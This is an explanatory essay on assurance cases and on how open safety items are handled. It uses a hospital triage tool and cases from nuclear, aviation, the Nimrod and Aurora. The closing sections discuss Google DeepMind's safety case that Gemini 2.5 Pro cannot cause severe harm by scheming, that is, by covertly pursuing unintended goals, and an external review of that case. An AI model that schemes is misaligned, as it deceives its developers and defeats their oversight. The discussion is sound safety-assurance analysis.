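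If the author deletes the lookup from the original calculation, the product rises from 0.846 to 0.855, so leaving out a dependency looks like an improvement. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this but reply that the shortened argument would no longer be logically complete unless the deleted part was redundant. They also say that the absolute values mean little and that the calculation is for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument.

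### When the claim is a failure rate

Sometimes the claim itself contains a probability. Suppose the lookup operator claims that the service misses at most one dangerous drug pair in 10,000, and the hospital is 99% confident in that claim. The hospital still has to allow for the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that weights the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it is not by the probability of each. In the worst case, the lookup misses every dangerous pair if the claim is wrong. Let y be the highest failure probability that the claim allows, and x the doubt that the claim holds. The probability of failure is then at most

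$$x + (1 - x)\,y$$

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0101. The operator claimed one miss in 10,000, but the hospital can rely on no better than about one miss in 99.

Nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt. If the operator made its claim ten times stronger, the bound would fall only from 0.0101 to 0.0100, whereas it would fall to 0.0051 if the hospital halved its doubt. A buyer therefore gains almost nothing from a stronger claim based on the same evidence.

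The worst case is often too pessimistic, since a service that misses more than one pair in 10,000 rarely misses them all. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, explains how a weaker backup claim helps. A manufacturer that argues for a very low accident rate may add evidence for a much weaker claim about that rate. Regulators like to see this evidence, and Strigini thinks they are right. It would be unnecessary if the main argument were certain to be correct, but it limits the initial risk if that argument is wrong. It stops helping after a while, as experience of safe operation accumulates.

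Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that, even if the operator's claim is wrong, the lookup misses at most one dangerous pair in 100. The bound becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times (0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1) \approx 0.0007$$

This is about one miss in 1,400, which is a large improvement given how modest the claim is. The hospital's 299 clean test pairs help justify the backup claim, but the 95% is a judgement that does not follow from the test alone.

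### The case against confidence scores

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used other theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposals gave one worked example with a plausible answer, and only two came with any empirical assessment.

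Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example to check that they understood the method. They then altered the inputs and looked for implausible results. They report such counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Bloomfield and Rushby go slightly further in their summary, writing that all 12 can give implausible results. The lack of counterexamples for the other three does not validate them, because Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method.

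Some of the counterexamples also test Bloomfield and Rushby's new formulas, and their 2025 report replies to them.

| Problem | What happens | Bloomfield and Rushby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| One weak premise among many | Nineteen strong premises hide a very weak one, and the total stays high | The weak premise would fail the logical check, so nobody would calculate a score |
| Splitting a premise | Averaging 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten premises at 95% gives 90.9% | The split is contrived, because each smaller body of evidence would deserve less confidence |
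| A doubtful list of hazards | Confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in safety falls only from 89.996% to 86.404% | Their method multiplies by the side-claim, so the result falls from 89.9% to 0.009% |

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about the hazard list is convincing, because a nearly worthless side-claim should leave the conclusion unsupported, and in their formula it does. Their reply about weak premises depends on an assessor refusing to call a weak claim true, but the method sets no threshold for refusing. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves score the frontier AI argument, whose first premise is at 48%, to show how the formula for successive stages works. An assessor who scored an argument with such a weak premise by averaging could hide a bad dataset.

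Choosing the formula is also hard. In the test-oracle example, Bloomfield and Rushby average 97%, 99% and 92% to get 96%, although the conclusion needs all three premises. Multiplying the three figures would give 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that averaging ignores how the premises depend on one another, and use a Bayesian network to model the dependencies.

Both sides agree that numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, as when decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. If the hospital's committee members give figures, they can at least discover that one means 60% and another 90%.

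Graydon and Holloway concluded that confidence methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They asked for controlled experiments or historical studies to support any claim that a method works better than the alternatives. In their report, Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with reasoning and worked examples, but include neither kind of study. The hospital can use the formulas to find its weakest dependency, but it has no evidence that a case scoring 0.85 is right 85% of the time.

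## When a claim may be called verified while items stay open

The hospital's safety committee cannot wait for every open item to close, because some never will. For example, the operator of the drug-interaction lookup has refused to release a copy of its database. The committee needs a way to describe claims that still have open items, but "verified" is ambiguous because people use it for three different verdicts.

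| Verdict | Meaning | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every premise of the claim has support | The scope of the claim |
| Conditionally verified | The claim holds provided that a named list of open items turns out as assumed | The list |
| Accepted | The remaining doubts are too small to change a particular decision | The decision, the doubts and the reasons for accepting them |

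A claim that earns none of these is unsupported, however much work has gone into it.

Readers can cite a verified claim without checking a list of open items, so verified status should be the hardest to earn. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) counts an obligation as proved only if somebody has shown that it holds under declared assumptions, and an inconclusive test does not count. Hardly any claim about a commercial service would meet that standard. A strict standard also gives authors a reason to relabel gaps as assumptions.

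A conditional verdict gives credit for finished work and shows what remains. But it is empty if its condition assumes the conclusion, as in "the tool is safe provided that it is safe". An author can make a verdict almost as empty, but less obviously so, by listing a condition they expect to fail. The committee also has to decide whether to use the tool, and a conditional verdict doesn't settle that. The most practical objection is that people drop the conditions when they summarise.

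Acceptance settles the decision, and it is the only verdict available for an item that will never close. But somebody has to judge which doubts are negligible, and that person may be biased after spending a year building the tool. A later reader may also mistake the decision to accept for evidence.

### Which doubts may remain

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's test for acceptance is that confidence must be "indefeasible", a term from the philosophy of knowledge. Doubts may remain if the author has identified them and is confident that none could change the decision. Authors and assessors can also use the test to decide when to stop work. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby word the test slightly differently, requiring that "no credible new information would change the assessment".

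To apply the test, the committee can imagine that an open item turns out badly and ask whether its decision would change. Suppose the hospital learned that the model supplier had trained on the licensed test letters. The tool was about as accurate on new letters as on the test letters, so the committee would probably decide the same way and can leave this doubt open. If the specialists found that thirty more of the letters graded routine were urgent, the committee would have to reconsider, so it cannot leave the doubt about the grades open on the same grounds.

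A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later, because Bloomfield and Rushby ignore accepted doubts when they assess whether an argument is sound and how much confidence it deserves. They therefore require a justification for each accepted doubt. The author has to consider how likely they are to have wrongly judged the doubt harmless and how bad the consequences could be, then show that the combined risk is below a threshold. They also have to count minor doubts, since the total risk from many of them can exceed the threshold.

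In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company listed defeaters against this argument but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, interpreted this as accepting the risks. They found no estimate of those risks and no justification for accepting them, and concluded that nobody could accept them while the defeaters remained.

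This reading is strict, and it comes from a team that includes one of the method's inventors. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, where open defeaters would be normal.

### Doubts about matters outside the author's control

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by where they arise in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* summarises their three categories and tentatively proposes a fourth category, contextual doubt.

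| Category | The doubt | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | A reasoning step may have a gap | The list of ways an urgent letter could wait too long may be incomplete |
| Evidential | Several items of evidence may share a small weakness | All the hospital's own test results come from the same six weeks |
| Interior | A step is logically valid but may not fit this use | The formula for clean tests is correct, but doctors who reuse old letters make the results less independent |
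| Contextual | Something outside the developer's control may affect safety | The model supplier may change its filters without notice |

Most doubts about suppliers are contextual. The paper connects them to the conditions a system is designed to operate in and suggests monitoring the system in service as one way to manage them.

Before accepting a contextual doubt, the author must assess its risk, which can be difficult. In the paper's cyberattack example, the developer might not detect a new kind of attack within a day, and nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined. Monitoring is supposed to deal with such attacks, but the doubt is about the monitoring itself. One option the paper suggests is to rely more on resilience and argue that the system could cope with whatever happened.

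The hospital is in an easier position than that developer. It cannot predict how the supplier will change its filters, but it can require clinicians to read every letter within a fixed number of days, which limits how long any change in the ranking can delay a letter.

### Conditional verification of software

Programmers have an exact form of the conditional verdict. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a program together with assertions, which are statements that should be true at particular points in the program. One assertion might be that a list is in order after the program sorts it.

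Checking software first tries to verify each assertion by itself. If that fails, it tries again, assuming that all the earlier assertions hold. Each assertion ends up verified, conditionally verified, falsified or unknown, which means the checker ran out of time. For a conditional result, the system records which assertions it assumed and traces them back to the ones that nobody has verified. Wu and colleagues call the resulting list the dependency closure.

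| Assertion | Result | Assumed during the check | Dependency closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified | Nothing | Empty |
| B | Unknown | Not applicable | B |
| C | Conditionally verified | A and B | B |
| D | Conditionally verified | A, B and C | B |

The check on D assumed A, B and C, but A holds unconditionally and C depends only on B, so D depends only on B. Wu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with this shorter list of assumptions. If someone later verifies B, C and D become unconditional without another check.

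In tests on 17 programming tasks, the system produced 514 assertions. It verified 474 unconditionally and five conditionally, and left 35 unverified. The conditional assertions go into the program as comments tagged "cond" that list their conditions.

An unverified assertion stays in the closure even if the checker has found a counterexample to it, so a reader should check that none of the conditions is already known to be false. All the results, including the unconditional ones, apply to a reduced version of the program in which no loop runs more than five times, so an assertion that holds there may fail in the full program. Each comment includes this limit, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that partial checks could mislead people into thinking that the whole program is correct.

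### Proofs with unfinished parts

Mathematicians who write computer-checked proofs face the same question. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, an author can leave a placeholder for a missing part of a proof and continue with the rest. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) grades such work on five levels, from 0 for ordinary prose to 4 for a result that the maintainers of Lean's main library have reviewed. At Level 2, a theorem's own proof is complete but depends on other parts that are unfinished. The theorem reaches Level 3 only when everything it depends on is finished too.

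Their example is the inequality

$$\sqrt{ab} \le \frac{a+b}{2}$$

for numbers a and b that are not negative. It follows from the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative, because expanding the square gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0. An author who writes out this reasoning but leaves a placeholder for the fact about squares has a Level 2 proof. Everyone knows that squares are never negative, but the rule makes no exception for obvious gaps.

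A proof's level also depends on where the author puts a condition. If a theorem has the form "if H, then C", a complete proof can reach Level 3, because H is part of what the theorem states. If the theorem states only C and the proof leaves H unproved, the proof stops at Level 2. The two versions contain much the same information, but "if H, then C" is safer to pass on because anyone who quotes it also quotes the condition.

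This could tempt an author to add a convenient condition and still claim the original result. Mickus and Petkevičius therefore give each theorem a second grade for whether its formal statement matches the source. A theorem with an extra condition does not count towards the original claim, even if its proof is sound.

### How conditions get lost

Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten targets in a collaborative project on faster methods of multiplying whole numbers. Three of the targets came from proposals that relied on five unproven assumptions, but the project's platform listed the targets without those assumptions. All three were still open, so nobody had claimed a false proof. But readers could mistake progress on the conditional proposals for progress on the harder, unconditional targets.

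Two other targets shared a pool of 126 entries, and one unfinished part blocked both. A query that returned at most 100 entries missed that part, so both targets looked finished.

Conditions can also be lost when someone reconstructs the requirements from the evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification*, studied the build and test jobs that run automatically when programmers change their code. Zhang separates whether the evidence is complete, whether it satisfies the requirement, and whether anyone may rely on the claim. For instance, a full record of a failed test is complete evidence that the requirement is not satisfied.

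Zhang wrote 45 test cases, of which a correct program should reject 31. A version that worked out the required jobs from the surviving records wrongly approved 12 of the 31, because deleting a record also deleted the requirement for it. A version that treated jobs of unknown status as unnecessary wrongly approved three. Zhang's full method took its requirements from the original instructions and made no errors. Because the cases were constructed, they show how these mistakes can happen but not how often they do. The full method could not approve any of 160 real archived runs, because the archives did not establish exactly which instructions each run had followed.

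The hospital would make the same mistake if it compiled its list of open items from its evidence folder. The winter trial has no file there, so the list would omit it. The hospital should instead compile the list from its claims and keep it separate from the folder.

Some summaries show that something is missing. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A score of 9 out of 10 shows that one doubt is open, but not whether it concerns the icon library or the hosted model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends communicating confidence to executives visually where possible, but a coloured box leaves little room to state a condition.

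None of these studies tested whether labels help. Wu and colleagues found that comments about verified facts helped people answer questions about a program, but they left the conditional facts out of that experiment.

The objection that conditions get lost is a good reason to state each condition in the same sentence as the claim. It is a weaker reason to give up conditional verdicts, because the alternatives are worse. Calling the claim "verified" would be false, and calling it "unsupported" would hide how much work is complete.

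### What does not carry over to empirical claims

The hospital can copy the bookkeeping from these methods, but its conditions are of a different kind.

VIVERRA's list of assumptions is complete because the software records every assertion it assumes, whereas the hospital's list contains only what people have thought of. A finished proof also remains valid, while evidence about a hosted model can go out of date after the supplier's next release.

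Small gaps also affect proofs and empirical claims differently. A proof with one missing step is unfinished, and no amount of numerical checking raises its level in ProofVMM. Under that rule, the hospital could never make progress, because nearly all its evidence is numerical. A theorem may be of no use if its condition is slightly false, but an empirical claim that is slightly off is often still useful. For example, a tool that finds 84.9% of urgent letters is almost as useful as one that finds 85%.

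Proofs about software can depend on facts about the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concerns programs that limit what AI agents can do, for example when they make payments. Its guarantee depends partly on who holds the payment credentials and which instructions the payment provider accepts. The paper lists the six assumptions behind its main theorem and names who should support each one. A hospital has no theorem, but it can also list its own conditions and name who should support each one.

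### The wing spar that did not pass

In an October 2026 trial, Tan withheld a pass from a wing spar design whose numbers looked good. A spar is the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. An AI model wrote the program that generated the spar's shape, which passed all 23 geometric checks. Conventional software then calculated the stresses by dividing the spar into a mesh of thousands of small elements.

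Such a calculation is trustworthy only if a finer mesh gives nearly the same answer. Before the run, Tan decided to count a stress result only if it changed by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. For buckling, the limit was 1%.

| Result | Change with the finer mesh | Final value | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stress in the flange (the spar's outer strip), leaving out a zone near the root | 25.9% | 246.5 megapascals | Below 469, where the metal yields | Referred to an engineer |
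| Load at which the spar buckles, as a multiple of the applied load | About 0.1% | 4.8 | At least 1.5 | Pass |

The calculated stress was only 53% of the yield value, but one mesh refinement had raised it from 182.6 to 246.5. The peak was at a corner of the spar's tip, where the model applied the load, and calculated stresses at such points can keep growing as the mesh gets finer. Tan did not establish whether this stress would, so the apparent margin was not reliable.

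Tan later examined the middle of the flange and found that stress there changed by only 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. Tan did not change the verdict, because this check was not part of the original rule. The rule made an exception for the spar's root but did not account for trouble at the tip. Tan recorded this omission as a fault in the rule, to correct before any future run.

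The trial also shows that "ready" does not mean "verified". All 17 parts of the workflow had met their evidence requirements before the run began, but three still ended with a referral to an engineer.

An experienced engineer might well accept this spar. An engineer applying the Assurance 2.0 test would ask whether a finer mesh could credibly raise the stress enough to change the decision. Tan's fixed rule leaves less to judgement, which is useful when the person judging wants the claim to pass, but it creates extra work when the rule is badly written. Tan wrote the rules, ran the single trial and judged the result, so the trial shows that people can follow such a procedure but not that it leads to better decisions.

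### A decision procedure

A committee can take each open item through five questions.

1. **Is the item material to this claim?** If not, it cannot stop the claim from being verified. The author keeps a note of it and moves on.
2. **Could a credible bad result reverse the committee's decision?** If not, the committee may accept the item as a residual doubt. It records its reasons and how many such doubts it will tolerate.
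3. **Can the author narrow the claim so that it no longer needs the item?** If so, the author rewrites the claim and rechecks every higher claim that relied on it.
4. **Does a guard cover the item?** If so, the author adds the guard to the argument and returns to the first question.
5. **Does the item have an owner, a deadline and an operating limit?** If so, the claim may be conditionally verified. Otherwise it is unsupported.

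A claim can be narrowed so far that it no longer supports the decision it was meant to inform. In their review of the Gemini argument, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show expert-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. A decision about deployment depends on the second claim.

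The operating limit in the fifth question restricts how people use the system while the item is open. It should protect patients even if the condition turns out to be false. Otherwise, the committee is only hoping the condition is true. If the author already expects the condition to fail, the claim should still be called unsupported.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for the record, with fields for the affected claim and the doubt's severity, status, reviewer, possible triggers and monitoring plan. The hospital can add fields for the owner, deadline and operating limit.

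### Three open items in the hospital tool

The lookup operator has not explained what its service returns while loading its nightly update. The service might return an empty list, which the tool would read as "no interactions". The specialists have not yet regraded 700 of the letters marked routine in the licensed dataset. The operator has also refused to release its database, so the hospital cannot check whether any drug pairs have disappeared.

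| Question | Replies during updates | Urgency grades | Missing drug pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material? | Yes, to the outage claim | Yes, to the ranking claim | Yes, to the claim that the lookup matches the published list |
| Could it reverse the decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if many pairs are missing |
| Can the claim be narrowed? | Not usefully, since the operator can move the update to another time | Partly, by lowering the accuracy figure | Not usefully |
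| Does a guard cover it? | Yes, completely | No | Yes, except for small losses |
| Owner, deadline and limit? | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Verdict | Verified | Conditionally verified | Accepted |

To guard against faulty replies, the hospital has the tool add a known dangerous pair of drugs to every query and treat any reply that omits this pair as a failure. Staff test the tool with empty, late and garbled replies, and it sends the letter to a clinician every time. They still don't know what the operator's service does at night, but the outage claim no longer depends on it.

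> **Verified:** If the model returns no valid score, or the lookup does not return the test pair within ten seconds, the tool sends the letter to a clinician unranked.

This wording excludes a reply that contains the test pair but omits other pairs. Such a reply would be a wrong answer rather than an outage, and the claim about the published list covers it.

The urgency grades are harder to deal with. The tool ranked 96 of the original 100 urgent letters high enough. Counting the two that the specialists have since found, that is 96 out of 102, or 94%, which is already below the 95% the hospital wanted from the hosted model. The author lowers the claim to 85%. The tool meets that figure if the specialists find no more than ten further urgent letters that it ranked low, because 96 out of 112 is 86%. At the rate so far they would find about seven, but they could easily find more than ten. The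 committee therefore sets an operating limit that does not depend on the result.

> **This claim is conditionally verified until 30 June.** The tool ranks at least 85% of the urgent letters in the licensed dataset high enough, provided that the 700 letters still to be regraded include no more than ten urgent letters that it ranked low. Until the regrading is complete, clinicians read every letter within five working days of arrival. The head of outpatient referrals is responsible for completing the regrading. If it is not complete by 30 June, this verdict lapses.

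The committee sets the figure of ten before the specialists resume work, for the same reason Tan fixed the mesh rule before the run. An urgent letter needs a specialist within two weeks, so the five-day limit leaves time to act even if the tool puts the letter last.

A conditional verdict would not suit the missing drug pairs, because the hospital may never be able to check the condition. The hospital relies on two safeguards instead. Each morning, the tool now checks a fresh random sample of fifty pairs from the published list. This check would have a 92% chance of detecting a loss on the first morning if one pair in twenty had disappeared, and a 97% chance of detecting it within a week if one in a hundred had. The tool also searches each letter for the 200 most dangerous pairs, using the pharmacists' own list.

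A smaller loss could still go unnoticed, but it would probably affect few letters, and clinicians would still read them. If the committee learned of such a loss, it would ask the operator to restore the pairs and keep using the tool.

> For ordering outpatient referrals, the committee accepts that the lookup's answers match the published list closely enough. A few pairs may be missing, and the hospital cannot check because it has no copy of the database. The committee accepts this doubt because daily checks would soon reveal a large loss and the pharmacists' list covers the most dangerous pairs. It will reconsider if the checks find more than ten missing pairs in a year.

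The top claim cannot be stronger than the weakest verdict beneath it. It is subject to the condition about the urgency grades, and the accepted doubt should appear beside it. The hospital has no winter results, so it limits the claim to April through October. If everything else in the case has support, the committee can call the tool conditionally verified for those months. A manager who has room for only a few words on a slide should write "conditional until 30 June".

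## How regulators and developers have decided with items still open

The hospital's committee wrote its own rules for open items and applied them to its own tool. Nuclear and aviation regulators have written such rules for products that companies build. Developers of driverless trucks and AI models mostly set their own rules and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows the danger of calling a safety case complete while many hazards are still open.

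### Reactor designs without a site

A company that wants to sell a reactor in Great Britain can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to assess the design before anyone has chosen a site. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) describes three steps that take about four years. The company and ONR spend a year agreeing what the assessment will cover. ONR then spends a year looking for problems that would rule the design out, and two years examining samples of the safety case in detail.

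A future operator, usually not the vendor, will choose the site, some of the equipment and the staff, so some of the evidence cannot exist yet. ONR therefore separates problems that the vendor should solve from evidence that only a later operator can provide.

| | GDA issue | Assessment finding |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A significant problem that ONR thinks somebody can solve | The general case is sufficient, but it will need more evidence later |
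| Effect on the verdict | ONR can give no more than an interim confirmation of the design | ONR can give a full confirmation |
| Who closes it | Normally the vendor, under a plan that ONR finds credible | The company that holds the licence for the site |
| Deadline | Before ONR will consider permitting safety-related construction | During detailed design, purchasing, construction or commissioning |

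ONR calls a problem worse than a GDA issue a significant and unacceptable shortfall, and it does not issue any confirmation to a vendor whose design has one.

ONR does not let a vendor call something a finding just because it is unfinished. The general case must already be sufficient, and at least one of six reasons must apply:

- closing the item needs information about the site
- it depends on the licensee's design choices
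- it concerns features or choices specific to the operator
- it depends on how the licensee organises its staff
- the plant has to be under construction or in commissioning
- it needs more design detail than ONR can reasonably expect at this stage

The list does not include lack of time or a supplier's refusal to answer. The hospital could use a similar test. Nobody can collect winter results before winter, so they resemble the evidence that a power station can produce only during commissioning. The 700 letters not yet regraded would fail the test, because the specialists could read them now.

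The interim confirmation is close to a conditional verdict. It lists every open GDA issue, and ONR considers issuing one only if the vendor has a credible plan and timetable for resolving each. ONR wants these confirmations to be exceptional and encourages vendors to close the issues promptly. If issues stay open for long, the vendor will probably keep changing the design, and codes and standards may change too, so ONR may have to reassess parts it had already accepted. Vendors withdrew two of the four designs in the first round, which began in 2007. The UK EPR completed its assessment in 2012, and the AP1000, whose assessment was paused for several years, completed it in 2017.

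Even a full confirmation does not allow anyone to build, which reduces the risk of leaving findings open. The confirmation has no binding legal status and lasts ten years. The operator still needs a site licence, and then ONR's permission, before safety-related construction can start. The hospital requires no further approvals after its committee approves the tool. Letters from real patients go into the queue the next morning, so an open item can do harm much sooner.

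ONR also limits how far a vendor can narrow the assessment. If a vendor asks it to assess one module of a multi-reactor plant without considering how the modules affect one another, ONR may agree, but it will issue only a statement of what it assessed, not a confirmation of the design. If the vendor leaves out systems that ONR would need to examine to reach a reasoned judgement, ONR won't begin the assessment. In the hospital example, a regulator would refuse to assess "the referral tool, excluding the hosted model".

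ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, extends the idea to a plant's whole life. An early safety case may consist mostly of intentions and principles, while the case for an operating plant needs far more detail and evidence. Each case should list the constraints and key assumptions it passes on to later stages, much as rail suppliers pass on application conditions. Inspectors look for evidence that the operator can trace each requirement from the safety case to the plant itself.

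### Known problems in certified aircraft

Aircraft software often enters service with known faults. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how to handle them in *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020). The guidance covers electronic systems whose failure could cause or contribute to a "Major", "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic" condition. Companies may use another method if EASA approves it as equally safe.

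Engineers write a problem report when they find odd behaviour, a departure from the development process, or a mistake in the project's records. A report counts as open if it has not been closed by the time of approval. To close it, the engineers must correct or fully mitigate the problem, verify the result, and then have a formal review confirm that the correction or mitigation worked.

| Class | Meaning | May it stay open at approval? |
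|---|---|---|
| Significant | It could lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | Only if mitigations or other reasons make its effect on safety acceptable |
| Functional | It affects a function, or could, but its effect on safety is minor or nil | Yes, with a record of any mitigations and operating limits |
| Process | The team departed from its process, in a way that cannot affect safety or function | Yes, with reasons |
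| Life-cycle data | A project document or record is deficient, but the process was followed | Yes, with reasons |

Each report gets one class, and if several fit, the company has to choose the most serious. This matters most when nobody knows what effect a problem has. Suppose a team did not completely verify a requirement because it missed a step in its process. The report should be Significant or Functional, because nobody has established whether the unverified requirement could affect safety. The team might prefer "Process" because it sounds harmless, but EASA uses almost exactly this example to show what does not belong in that class.

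The hospital could adopt that rule unchanged. An open item whose effect is unknown should start in the most serious class that might apply, and move to a lower one only when evidence supports it.

When a company classifies a problem, EASA lets it take account of its own mitigations, but it can count another company's mitigation only after validating it with that company. For example, the hospital's model supplier might want to call a scoring fault minor because a clinician reads every letter. Under EASA's rule, it would first have to check with the hospital whether clinicians do.

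Suppliers often don't know where their equipment will be installed. A partial loss of thrust counts as a minor effect for an engine considered by itself, but it can be much worse for an aircraft. If the engine maker cannot confirm that the effect on the aircraft will be minor at most, it should class the problem as Significant. The aircraft maker may later lower the class because it knows more about the installation. This rule probably produces some false alarms for the aircraft maker to sort through, but they are easier to correct than a fault the engine maker never mentioned.

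The supplier then sends a summary to every affected company. For each problem, the summary gives the conditions under which it occurs, in words the recipient can understand, and any known links to other open problems. The links matter because two problems that look minor in separate reports may be serious together. For the two more serious classes, the company also has to find the underlying technical cause. *AC 20-189* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the same four classes, and the two agencies developed the technical content together.

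Under this scheme, the hospital's unread letters would be a Significant item, because a tool that misses urgent referrals can harm patients. The item could stay open only if the five-day reading limit is enough protection. The committee does not run the outpatient department, so it would have to confirm with the department that its staff can keep to the limit.

### The Nimrod safety case

UK defence guidance distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report, which summarises the case at one point in a project. The report should set out the assumptions, the progress so far and what still needs resolving. Because the report is delivered at a milestone, often with a payment or a decision attached, people can easily treat delivering it as completing the case.

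According to Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company presented the task as complete and did not tell its customer how much remained. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

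The two groups overlap, so together they make up less than 70% of the hazards. One hazard in both groups was the risk of fire from a duct that carried very hot air close to fuel. Haddon-Cave concluded that this duct most probably ignited the fire that destroyed XV230 and killed all 14 people on board.

The project team took over the remaining hazards and classified them, rating the duct hazard "tolerable". The open item now had an owner and a risk rating, but the team had no adequate basis for the rating. An owner and a deadline can help get an item closed, as the hospital's decision procedure requires, but they are not evidence about the hazard.

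QinetiQ should have noticed the problems, but Haddon-Cave found that it supported the work without properly checking the reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they saw the open hazards as unfinished paperwork. That service history was little evidence that a rare fire would not happen, and nobody had analysed that risk properly.

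If the team had followed a rule like EASA's, the hazard would have started in the most serious class that could apply. The team would have needed a reason to lower it and could not have treated "unclassified" as a neutral label. That might not have saved the aircraft, because people who accepted a weak reason for "tolerable" might have accepted an equally weak reason for a lower class.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling these documents "risk cases" because the name "safety case" encourages people to assume the system is safe. British regulators kept the older name, but the Nimrod's lessons spread to other industries. ONR gives its nuclear inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings and traps listed in the review.

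### Aurora and the last few per cent

Aurora Innovation, a US company that develops self-driving systems for trucks, reported progress on its safety case to investors as a percentage. This figure, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, was the weighted share of claims that Aurora had completed for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. The measure was already above 90% in October 2024, when Aurora postponed the launch from the end of that year to April 2025. Aurora then closed the safety case for the route and began driverless deliveries in spring 2025, without needing a regulator to approve the case first.

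Aurora's rule was stricter than ONR's or EASA's in that Aurora planned to close every claim for the route before launch. It kept the task manageable by starting with one route and driving only by day, which limited what the claims had to cover. Claims about night driving or other roads could wait because no driverless truck would depend on them yet.

The percentage of completed claims is little help in judging whether it is safe to launch. Suppose 38 of the 40 claims in the hospital's case are complete, or 95%. The two open claims are that the urgency grades are right and that the tool works in winter. The top claim depends on both, so the hospital cannot conclude that the tool is 95% safe, or that it is safe with 95% confidence. The percentage also doesn't show which items are open, and neither does a count of resolved defeaters.

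The hospital could also raise the figure without doing any work. If it split the finished claim about outages into 20 smaller claims, one for each error message, it would have completed 57 of 59, or 97%. Giving the urgency grades more weight than an error message would help, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a reader who sees only the total cannot check them. The figure also counts a claim as complete if somebody closed it based on wrong test grades.

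The remaining work may also be harder, because teams tend to finish the easy claims early. A project that took a year to reach 95% may therefore need much longer than three weeks for the rest. Aurora's delay fits this pattern, though one company's schedule is weak evidence.

A percentage has its faults, but it would have been useful on the Nimrod. A customer who asked what share of the hazards was still open would have been told 40%, and could hardly have treated the work as finished. A low completion percentage is a good reason to stop, but when the percentage is high, the reader still needs to ask which claims are missing.

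A supplier can disagree with a developer even when the case is complete. Aurora had closed every claim it had written for the launch, but soon afterward, in May 2025, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its system did not need the person to operate safely. An author should therefore ask suppliers whether they accept the planned use before counting the last claim as closed.

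### Google DeepMind's published argument

Developers of advanced AI models have started to publish safety cases, but readers cannot always tell what decision a case is meant to support. This is the main difficulty with Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company cited the argument in the document that accompanied the model's release but later described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory, so the outside reviewers could not tell what the argument was for.

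*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that people may mistake a provisional or narrow argument for a complete deployment case. The wording of the published argument makes this mistake easy. The claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" (had goals its developer did not intend). Most of the text covers only harm through scheming, and the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly" incapable of it. Anyone who copies the diagram into a presentation is therefore presenting a broader and more certain claim than the text supports. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it expected human oversight to prevent any severe harm.

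The reviewers list about 20 defeaters against the argument, and Google DeepMind had already pointed out half of them. That is much better disclosure than the Nimrod's customer received. But the published case does not separate the defeaters that should block deployment from those that could wait.

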